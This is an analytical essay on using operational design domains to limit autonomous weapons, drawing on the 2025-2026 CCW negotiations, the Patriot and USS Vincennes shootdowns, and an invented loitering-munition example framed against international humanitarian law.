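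The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it briefly carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to lose its military character between activation and impact, so a judgement made in advance stays valid for longer. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on the wounded and on combatants who are surrendering.

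Unlike these limits, an ODD can expand as evidence accumulates, so a weapon proved reliable in towns could in principle be approved for use there. A rule that kept autonomous weapons away from civilians would still bar it from towns. The ICRC's approach is cruder but much easier to verify, because an outsider can tell whether a strike took place in a town without seeing any test data. Weapons would still need testing, since a recogniser can also fail in an empty desert. The two kinds of limit could sensibly work together, with the ICRC's as the outer boundary and the tested conditions as the inner one.

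### The Geneva text, from December 2025 to September 2026

The main international negotiations on these limits take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in Geneva to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. The group worked by consensus, so any delegation could block proposed wording.

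The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft as of December 2025, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. They should confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and prevent a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. The draft also includes a measure on timely deactivation and self-destruction.

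Most of these are mission limits. The draft covers legal reviews and realistic testing in a separate part, and no clause requires missions to stay within the approved conditions or approval to stay within the tested ones. The list also doesn't mention weather, sensors or countermeasures. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate would cover them indirectly, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a machine-learning weapon in fog if it hasn't been tested in fog. But a state that read the text narrowly could comply with the listed limits and still know very little about how the weapon would behave within them.

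The chair's draft report of July 2026 was stronger on this point. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 kept the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 36 set out measures for human judgement and control. Paragraph 39(c) added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the testing provisions called for realistic and variable operational environments. But the draft dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC had read this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, and it asked the group to restore it and to add a ban on weapons that target people.

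The draft changed considerably in the final week. In an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he had deleted the old paragraph 34, on manufacture and transfer, so some later paragraphs were renumbered. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL, and said he had added an explanation of what they required in that context. He sent paragraphs 34 to 37, including those on human control, to informal talks that evening. Several delegations called the text a possible compromise, but Switzerland warned that any further deletion or weakening could endanger the whole package.

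The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, in a sitting that ran into the early hours of 5 September. The final version left out the requirements of predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that it also dropped references to explainability, traceability, design and development, and attributes the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch is an interested party, but Austria, which also wants a treaty, told a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

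Paragraphs 32 and 36 are harder to trace. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed to it. The best evidence of the two paragraphs' final content is a statement Türkiye made a few hours before adoption, explaining how it read the text. In the United Nations transcript, which is also automatic, Türkiye lists paragraph 32 among those that then used the word "must". This suggests that paragraph 32 was still there, perhaps with "it is prohibited" changed to "must" or "must not". Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. That reservation would be pointless unless 36(d) still restricted a system's ability to change its mission.

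The chair's summary a week later supports the same reading. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, he describes the report as requiring control and human judgement and specifying how people exercise them. He also mentions a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. The phrase "in different circumstances" is the closest his summary comes to a duty to know the tested conditions. However, neither he nor Türkiye quoted the operative wording, so the December draft's limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements may not have survived word for word.

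The group's characterisation of an autonomous weapon distinguishes a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks out the objects. The chair recorded a clarification on the last evening that a system picking out objects within a class remains an autonomous weapon. A weapon ordered to strike "any launcher in this square" therefore does not fall outside the rules merely because a person chose the class and the square.

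### What the text binds states to do

Several states deny that the report creates any new duty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create nor expand obligations. It read each "must" as referring to duties a state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also refused to accept that the paragraphs reflect settled customary law, or that the references to human control set a standard beyond existing IHL. On that view, a state must conduct a legal review only if it already had a duty to do so.

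Russia welcomed the report but told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control. Even among supporters, France reminded delegations that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal told them that the group was not codifying or developing international law.

These readings are correct about the report's legal form. They matter a great deal for the limits on duration and number of engagements, because IHL sets no maximum for either. A state that treats the elements as a restatement of existing law can therefore argue that it may choose any figure its lawyers consider compatible with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The readings matter less for the ban on effects that a user cannot anticipate and limit, because the existing prohibition of indiscriminate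 attacks already covers much of what that ban would prohibit.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. It agreed to give a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference settled on "develop" as a compromise after some delegations objected to "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries favoured a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

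The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before, Anews reports. The agreed mandate gives the experts until about the end of 2028. In the meantime, a commander's duty to keep a weapon that uses machine learning within tested conditions has to come from existing IHL or from national rules, which can differ widely, as the British and American directives do.

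## Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988: weapons used outside their assumed conditions

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. Official inquiries recorded both cases in enough detail to examine whether a written operational design domain would have changed the outcome.

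The Patriot and Vincennes cases are relevant because people decided in advance what to treat as hostile, then sent the weapon to a place with very different traffic from what they had planned for. Engineers had written the rules that Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, used to track and label objects, so the cases can't show how a trained recogniser behaves on unfamiliar images. On the Vincennes, the captain also turned the firing key himself.

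### A missile defence among 41,000 friendly flights

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. The coalition in Iraq had about 60 batteries, assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

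Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. The board called Patriot's operating methods, displays and software a "poor match" for these conditions. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

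The Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets in all, and nearly a fifth of those engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft. But the two losses came in 41,000 sorties, a rate of one in 20,500, which makes the error hard to find in testing. If every flight carried the same risk, a test with 100 friendly flights would have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need about 61,000 flights for a 95% chance. Evaluators therefore need simulators that can load a Patriot battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

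### How Patriot came to have an automatic mode

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it close to an autonomous weapon.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to a different mission. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate far more risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects that could be mistaken for a target.

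Early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance for units was not to use that mode. This written operating limit addressed much of what went wrong in 2003.

The limit ended during the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because operators cannot manage every step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available. The Army then came to rely on that mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In terms of the four sets, the Army enlarged the approved domain beyond the tested conditions. Firing at Scuds could provide evidence about how the system performed against ballistic missiles, but little about how well it could tell aircraft from missiles in crowded airspace.

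Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and felt that events had proved him right, so he is not a neutral witness. But his main point matches that of the Defense Science Board, which had no such history with the Army.

### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On their radar display, a US Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

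The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. Patriot classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they reflected the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

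Another characteristic was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could query in Mode 4 but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. Aircraft with failed IFF had a procedure to follow, but it could help only a crew who knew about the failure. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

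The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The plan for protecting friendly aircraft relied on their replies to IFF, so conditions no longer matched the plan's assumptions when the Tornado stopped replying. But the approved domain was already wider than the evidence supported. According to the Defense Science Board, IFF Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. By letting silence count as a sign of hostility, the approval ignored these known results.

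A written domain would have been most useful before the battery went on watch. It could have required a data link to headquarters and a full set of IFF codes before the crew fired at anything except a ballistic missile. The battery had neither, and anyone with a checklist could have discovered this before the Tornado appeared. But the requirement would have left the crew with no defence against a real anti-radiation missile, so a commander in the first days of a war might well have waived it.

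### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In another incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar. If so, the Patriot system helped cause the attack without launching anything. A domain that governs only when a weapon may fire would not address this danger, because a pilot may take radar tracking as the start of an attack. Neither account establishes whether the battery was operating outside any limit its commanders had set, so the incident cannot be attributed to one failed inclusion.

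After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so the system could remain in automatic mode without firing and commanders could take a second look at each track. Then one system reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who controlled engagements at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

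According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired an interceptor, which searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* also mentions the death of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

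The standby order was a sensible mission limit, but a single command removed it, which the commander had not intended. Interference was also an operating condition, and a domain could have specified how much the radar could tolerate before its tracks became unreliable. If testers had not measured this, the approved domain again extended beyond the tested conditions. A domain would probably have helped less with the command, because the tactical director needed to know what "ready" would make the launchers do.

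The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from engaging without specific permission, even in self-defence. This restricted the mission so tightly that Patriot could rarely have fired at a ballistic missile in time. Luckily, no more missiles came. An operational design domain imposed after a disaster can easily be too narrow, because people focus on the last error rather than the threat the weapon was there to stop.

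### Iran Air 655

The US Navy developed Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers and missiles, chiefly to protect fleets at sea from massed air and missile attack. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Navy sent the Vincennes to the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting oil tankers. The main threat was the Silkworm, an Iranian anti-ship missile that could be launched from the shore. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, strongly endorses the deployment in his covering memo to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. But Crowe also warns that operating close to an airfield can severely erode the advantages of Aegis.

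The Vincennes's long-range radar was supposed to give the crew time. An aircraft closing at six nautical miles a minute takes about 23 minutes to travel from 150 miles away to 10. The ship first detected Iran Air 655 at 47 miles, just after take-off, which at that speed left about six minutes before the aircraft came within 10 miles.

Civil air traffic was heavy, with eighteen commercial routes crossing the Gulf and covering at least half of its navigable waters. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Commanders had warned ships to expect an attack around the 4 July holiday. They first sent the ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

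On 3 July, Iranian small boats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:43 GMT the cruiser and another US warship opened fire on the boats. Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The Vincennes sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies but got no answer. Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he would engage at 20 miles, but held fire when the aircraft reached that distance. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, and all 290 people aboard died.

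Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported.

| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | The airliner's assigned code throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing continuously, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending as it neared the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing on an attack path |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, about three miles from the centre | Veering off its route |

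The Vincennes probably did receive a military code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had left the identification query aimed at the airfield, and atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far. The speed reports did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter, because airliners of this type normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

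Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. The operator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

### Which limits failed on the Vincennes

An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas on a published route was one of the most predictable events in the Gulf, so conditions stayed within the mission's limits, but those limits were too loose. Ships had local guidance to label "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas therefore started with that label and kept it unless it met certain criteria. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, ordered a correction after the shootdown.

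The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship engaged an aircraft, except in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. The exception applied once the crew believed that an F-14 was heading for them and ignoring warnings. A written operational design domain with a similar exception would have been just as easy to set aside.

The Vincennes was also approved for conditions in which its crew had not been fully tested. In an exercise off the Philippines on 9 May, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among normal air traffic. They distinguished friends from attackers mainly by Mode 4, the encrypted military system for identifying friendly aircraft. Neither an airliner nor an Iranian fighter can answer an American Mode 4 query, so the exercise gave little evidence that the crew could tell the two apart. The ship also missed two exercises for Gulf deployments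 because the Navy had sent it early.

A written domain might have exposed this gap by listing "civil aircraft without military IFF" and requiring evidence for it. The Navy could then have added the missing exercises, put altitude on the large screens, or given the ship a radio for talking to air traffic control. US ships in the Gulf had a single radio for civil frequencies, which they kept on the distress channel. Retuning it could take an hour. The domain would probably not have kept the Vincennes out of the Gulf, since the Silkworm threat was real. It probably would not have stopped Rogers in the last minute either, when he believed he was defending his crew.

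Patriot was sent to counter ballistic missiles and the Vincennes to counter Silkworm missiles, but each fired in self-defence at something else. A domain written only for those threats would not have covered the decisions to fire. The American directive leaves a similar gap by exempting such operator-supervised defences from senior review.

### Later incidents

The Army changed Patriot training after 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced something they had not seen or trained for. This suggests that the Army had added the known accidents to the tested conditions but had not prepared crews well for new situations.

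On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. As in Kuwait in 2003, the crew were on guard against missiles while friendly aircraft flew nearby, but these facts do not establish that the same inclusion failed. If the aircraft's identification signal was lost, actual conditions may have moved outside the mission limits. If the ship had never practised with that carrier's aircraft, the approval may have gone beyond the evidence. An error by a well-prepared crew with good data would fit neither description.

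### Human error or operating conditions

Many people attribute these shootdowns to human error and stress. The evidence is strongest for the Vincennes, because at least one operator reported that the aircraft was descending when the available altitude data correctly showed it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined the crew's behaviour for the inquiry. Crist's memo on the inquiry relies on "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit what they expect. The operator was eventually yelling his reports, and a senior officer passed them on without looking at the display in front of him. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

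Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. He thought that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted no differently. He also thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone had been decisive. Crowe was defending the captain, and he placed the main blame on Iran. The Pentagon admitted error but cleared the captain and crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). But Crowe's argument is uncomfortable for the Navy, because if a crew that made no mistakes would also have fired, the cause was the combination of a gun battle, a nearby airfield and a rule that presumed aircraft from Iran hostile.

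Crowe and Crist differ on whether the human error was necessary for the disaster, but the operating conditions were necessary either way. The same crew could have made the same mistake in the open ocean, with no airliner in range, without causing the disaster.

For Patriot, the explanations based on training and operating conditions overlap. Hawley blames the Army for trusting automation naively and for reducing its crews' training and experience after 1991. The RAF inquiry also lists training as a factor, but it describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. They had practised recognising generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms, and were taught to react quickly and trust the system. They followed this training in conditions it had not covered. Ivor Caplin, then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004).

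*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents can also originate in how armed forces acquire and develop software, using the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as cases. Hawley supports part of this argument, describing a process in which officials set detailed requirements at the start and leave most evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when it is too late to change much. On that view, a domain drafted just before approval would mostly record problems that were no longer practical to correct.

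The human explanation still matters because the people who write, approve and obey a domain are prone to the same overconfidence as the crews. The Army had a written limit on Patriot's automatic mode and abandoned it after an apparent success. But better training alone would leave crews exposed to rare errors that add up over thousands of flights. When a weapon depends on human supervision, its domain should therefore include what the crew has practised, how busy they are and whom they can contact, as well as the weather and the traffic.

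## Writing the domain: civilians, target classes and countermeasures as parameters

An operational design domain for a weapon lists the conditions in which it works as parameters, each with a value that a person or a sensor can check. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area while searching for a target, are a useful example because conditions can change a lot between launch and strike. INSS's *Loitering Munitions* (2025), a profile from an Israeli security institute, traces them to American and German work on suppressing mobile air defences about fifty years ago. Their warheads weigh between 3 and 50 kg. With some models, an operator picks the target during the flight.

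The munition in this invented example searches for and attacks air-defence radars in open desert without an operator. It detects a radar's transmissions with a radio receiver and steers towards them. It then uses a camera and a learned recogniser to look for the vehicle that carries the antenna, since the crew may have switched the radar off by then. If the recogniser finds a match, the munition dives and explodes. A commander plans to send two of these munitions over a square of desert for half an hour, in support of an air raid. The table sets out the limits, with article numbers from Additional Protocol I.

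| Parameter and value | Legal rule served | Who supplies the value | Can the weapon sense it? | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place: a square 20 km across | Ban on indiscriminate attacks (51(4)) | Commander | Yes, by satellite positioning and motion sensors | The enemy falsifies the satellite signal |
| Duration: 30 minutes | Proportionality (51(5)(b)) and precautions (57(2)) | Commander | Yes, with its own clock | The launch slips and the intelligence goes out of date |
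| Engagements: two at most | Proportionality (51(5)(b)) | Commander | Only its own strike | Both munitions hit the same radar |
| Terrain: open desert without buildings | Distinction (48) | Test engineers, then map staff | Partly, from a stored map and its camera | The map omits a new camp |
| Weather: visibility above 3 km | Verifying the target (57(2)(a)(i)) | Test engineers, then forecasters | Partly, from the contrast in its images | Dust rises after launch |
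| Target class: two types of military air-defence radar | Definition of a military objective (52(2)) | Lawyers and engineers | Only through the target profile | A civilian radar or vehicle matches the profile |
| Civilian presence: none known in the square | Proportionality (51(5)(b)) and minimising harm (57(2)(a)(ii)) | Intelligence staff | Poorly | A family drives in after the last reconnaissance picture |
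| Jamming: positioning and data link both work | Cancelling an attack (57(2)(b)) | Test engineers, then intelligence staff | It can detect a lost signal, but may accept a false one | An order to abort never arrives |
| Decoys: only the two types used in testing | Verifying the target (57(2)(a)(i)) | Test engineers, then intelligence staff | Only if the recogniser can reject them | The enemy builds a third type |

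In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort limits on autonomous weapons by whether they control the weapon's settings, the environment, or how people supervise and intervene. Whoever drafts a domain also has to ask who can tell, after launch, whether each parameter's value still holds.

### Who can check each value

The munition can measure time and position for itself. Time is more dependable, because an enemy can falsify a satellite positioning signal but can't easily interfere with a clock inside the munition. The limit on engagements needs no sensor if the commander launches only two munitions and each can strike only once.

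The ICRC holds that users must understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors, just as the user of a laser-guided bomb needs to know how smoke affects the laser. The munition can measure terrain and weather only indirectly. Its camera records image contrast, which falls in dust but also over ground that is as warm as the target. A domain that specifies a visibility of 3 km could therefore also specify a minimum image contrast, which the munition can check in flight.

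Information about civilian presence comes almost entirely from intelligence, such as reconnaissance pictures, maps of desert tracks and knowledge of where herders graze their animals. The camera covers only a small part of the square at a time and can't show who is inside a vehicle or a tent. A report of "no civilians" therefore describes an earlier moment, and the domain should state how old that report may be at launch.

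The enemy controls decoys, camouflage and jamming, so a domain can't guarantee that there will be no decoys, but it can state which types the recogniser rejected in testing. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, includes air-defence suppression in a fictional border conflict. It lists electronic interference and failure to tell active systems from decoys among the main risks of that mission.

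A strike on a decoy in empty desert mostly wastes a munition. It becomes a legal problem if civilians are near the decoy, or if decoys are so common that the commander should expect less military advantage from each strike. If half the apparent radars are decoys, the expected advantage is roughly halved. Camouflage mainly causes the weapon to fail to detect real targets, but engineers may respond by loosening the target profile until the recogniser also accepts ordinary lorries. Jamming can cut the link a commander would use to call off the attack.

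Persi Paoli and colleagues give each variable in their scenarios a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. A domain needs the uncertain version too, because a rule that covers only "civilians present" and "civilians absent" can't be applied when nobody knows whether civilians are there. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 treated a missing identification reply as a sign of hostility. In a cautious domain, an unknown value would count as outside the limits.

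### Why duration matters

Suppose civilian vehicles enter the square at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ an hour. If a mission of t hours is divided into n very short intervals, the chance that no vehicle enters during a given interval is about 1 − λt/n. The chance that none enters during the whole mission is then about (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one vehicle is 1 − e^(−λt).

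If λ is 0.2, or one vehicle every five hours on average, the chance that a vehicle enters is about 10% over half an hour and 70% over six hours. A commander who wanted to keep it below 5% would have about 15 minutes. These figures assume that the square was empty at launch. If the last reconnaissance picture was two hours old at launch, the half-hour period becomes two and a half hours, and the chance that a vehicle has entered rises to 39%, although it may have left again.

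The chance of an entry also depends on the size of the square. If vehicles cross the desert evenly in all directions, they enter at a rate proportional to the length of the square's boundary. Doubling the sides therefore doubles λ, which raises the chance of an entry as much as doubling the duration would.

A vehicle that enters the square is not necessarily in danger, but if the munition examined every vehicle that entered and wrongly flagged 2% of them, a thousand half-hour missions would produce about two wrong matches and a thousand six-hour missions about 24.

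λ is the hardest number to establish. An analyst who watched the square for ten hours and counted two vehicles would estimate 0.2 an hour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.7. For a half-hour mission, the chance of an entry could therefore be anywhere between 1% and 30%. If the same average traffic travelled in convoys of ten, the chance of any vehicle entering within six hours would fall to 11%, but ten would arrive at once. An air raid could itself send people fleeing across desert that was empty the day before. The formula is more useful for comparing durations than for certifying that a square is empty.

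### Military by nature and military by use

A target class works as a parameter only if objects that look the same to the sensor also have the same legal status. Air-defence radars, which the ICRC counts among military objectives by nature, nearly meet this condition, but lorries do not. One lorry may be taking ammunition to the front while an identical one carries a family's furniture. The two can produce the same image, so more training data won't help the recogniser separate them.

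The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon intended to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. By contrast, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine.

An object can also become a military objective because of its location, as a hill might, or its purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use it. A camera can show that an object is a bridge, but not that the enemy plans to send troops across it. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that it is civilian. A high recogniser score doesn't remove that doubt, because it measures how closely a truck resembles the trucks in the training images, not what the truck is being used for.

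Even a military radar is not always a lawful target. If friendly troops captured it an hour earlier, destroying it would offer no military advantage, although it would look the same. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons but accepts that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, and that some anti-tank weapons may strike farm or construction machinery. "Radar" would therefore be too broad a target class, and the domain should exclude any area with a civilian radar whose signals resemble those of the two approved types.

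A military radar might also help guide civilian aircraft. The ICRC says that an attacker must consider indirect harm to civilians if it is reasonably foreseeable. The munition can't sense that harm, so the planners would have to find out about the radar's civilian role before launch.

### Surrender, injury and civilian status

Even if the munition is limited to radars, people are still at risk, because radars have crews. Attackers must not target combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. The ICRC argues that no target profile can reliably capture these protections. States don't even agree on what a white flag means. Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate, France and Belgium as surrender. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one preparing to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently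 or move towards the enemy for medical help.

Civilian status can depend on intention. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is taking a direct part in hostilities and may be attacked if he does so to help the other side, but he remains protected if he does so for personal gain. Even a perfect recording of his movements might not show his motive.

Nathan Wood thinks the standard in this argument is stricter than the law's. Combatants must express their intention to surrender clearly, so attackers don't have to guess at it. He says machines can recognise standard gestures such as raised hands, and that some platforms already do. The law judges an attacker's treatment of injured combatants by the information reasonably available to the attacker, and doesn't expect a pilot to see what an infantryman in the same trench would see. Wood also thinks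 a machine can recognise many direct acts of hostility, such as aiming a rifle. But he concedes that a lookout, or someone directing mortar fire by phone, is hard to detect, and suggests that a conservative program would treat such people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence otherwise.

Wood is persuasive about what the law expects of a distant attacker. But if the duty depends only on what the attacker can see, armed forces could reduce it by choosing a weapon that detects less. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. If a crewed aircraft could have checked the radar site first, the commander may have to send one.

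In the desert, the radar's crew might switch off the set and walk away. They may be surrendering or hiding from this kind of munition, but the receiver detects no signal in either case. The domain can't define surrender in terms the munition could apply, but it can exclude situations in which surrender is likely, such as when friendly troops are closing in on the radar. It could also forbid a second strike on a radar that the first munition has hit, since anyone still there may be wounded or helping the wounded.

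### Proportionality and the worst case

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a targeting system that would apply the legal tests itself. It would treat an attack as proportionate if IH/MA ≤ p, where IH is expected incidental harm, MA is anticipated military advantage, and p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. People would score possible outcomes against values such as civilian life, and a program would learn from those scores to predict the scores of new outcomes. The proposal is exploratory, and Kwik and colleagues don't claim that such a system is feasible. They also acknowledge that human commanders don't quantify harm or advantage, and that these assessments are often described as qualitative and subjective.

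IHL doesn't set a value for p, the highest acceptable ratio of expected harm to military advantage, or a common unit for comparing a radar with a human life. Even if a state chose both, the munition could not keep the calculation up to date. Suppose destroying a radar before an air raid scores 10 for advantage and 0.5 for expected harm. The ratio is 0.05, so the strike is allowed if p is 0.1. If headquarters then cancels the raid and the advantage falls to 1, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the strike is no longer allowed, but the munition can't sense any change.

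The ICRC accepts that an attacker may assess the advantage of each radar strike in light of a wider attack on the enemy's air defences. The advantage then depends on events far outside the square. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what could keep a proportionality assessment valid until just before each strike, but leave the answer to the states using their scenarios. For the radar-hunting munition, part of the answer is to end the mission when the raid ends, and to be able to recall the munitions if headquarters cancels the raid.

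Ranking options by ratio can also favour the more harmful one. To minimise harm, Kwik and colleagues would select the option with the lowest IH/MA. An attack with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2, so it would rank above one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4, whose ratio is 0.25. The rule would result in twice the harm even if the commander needed an advantage of only 4.

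Mission limits allow a commander to make the judgement without a formula. The commander can consider the worst case the limits permit, which is a strike on the least valuable radar in the square, at the least useful moment of the half-hour, with the most civilians who could foreseeably be near it. If the expected harm would not be excessive then, it would not be excessive in any other case within the limits. One human judgement before launch can therefore cover every strike, as the ICRC requires. The ICRC agrees that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints. The judgement still depends on a sound estimate of the worst case.

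This is the best argument that limits can suffice in sparse settings. In open desert, the worst case may be a single vehicle near the antenna, and a shorter mission or more recent information makes even that less likely. In a town, it could be a full bus or a block of flats, and limits tight enough to exclude both might leave the munition nowhere to operate. Kwik and colleagues go further, saying that no proportionality test is needed where only military objects are present. But a desert with a 10% chance of a civilian vehicle doesn't quite meet that condition, so the commander must still judge proportionality.

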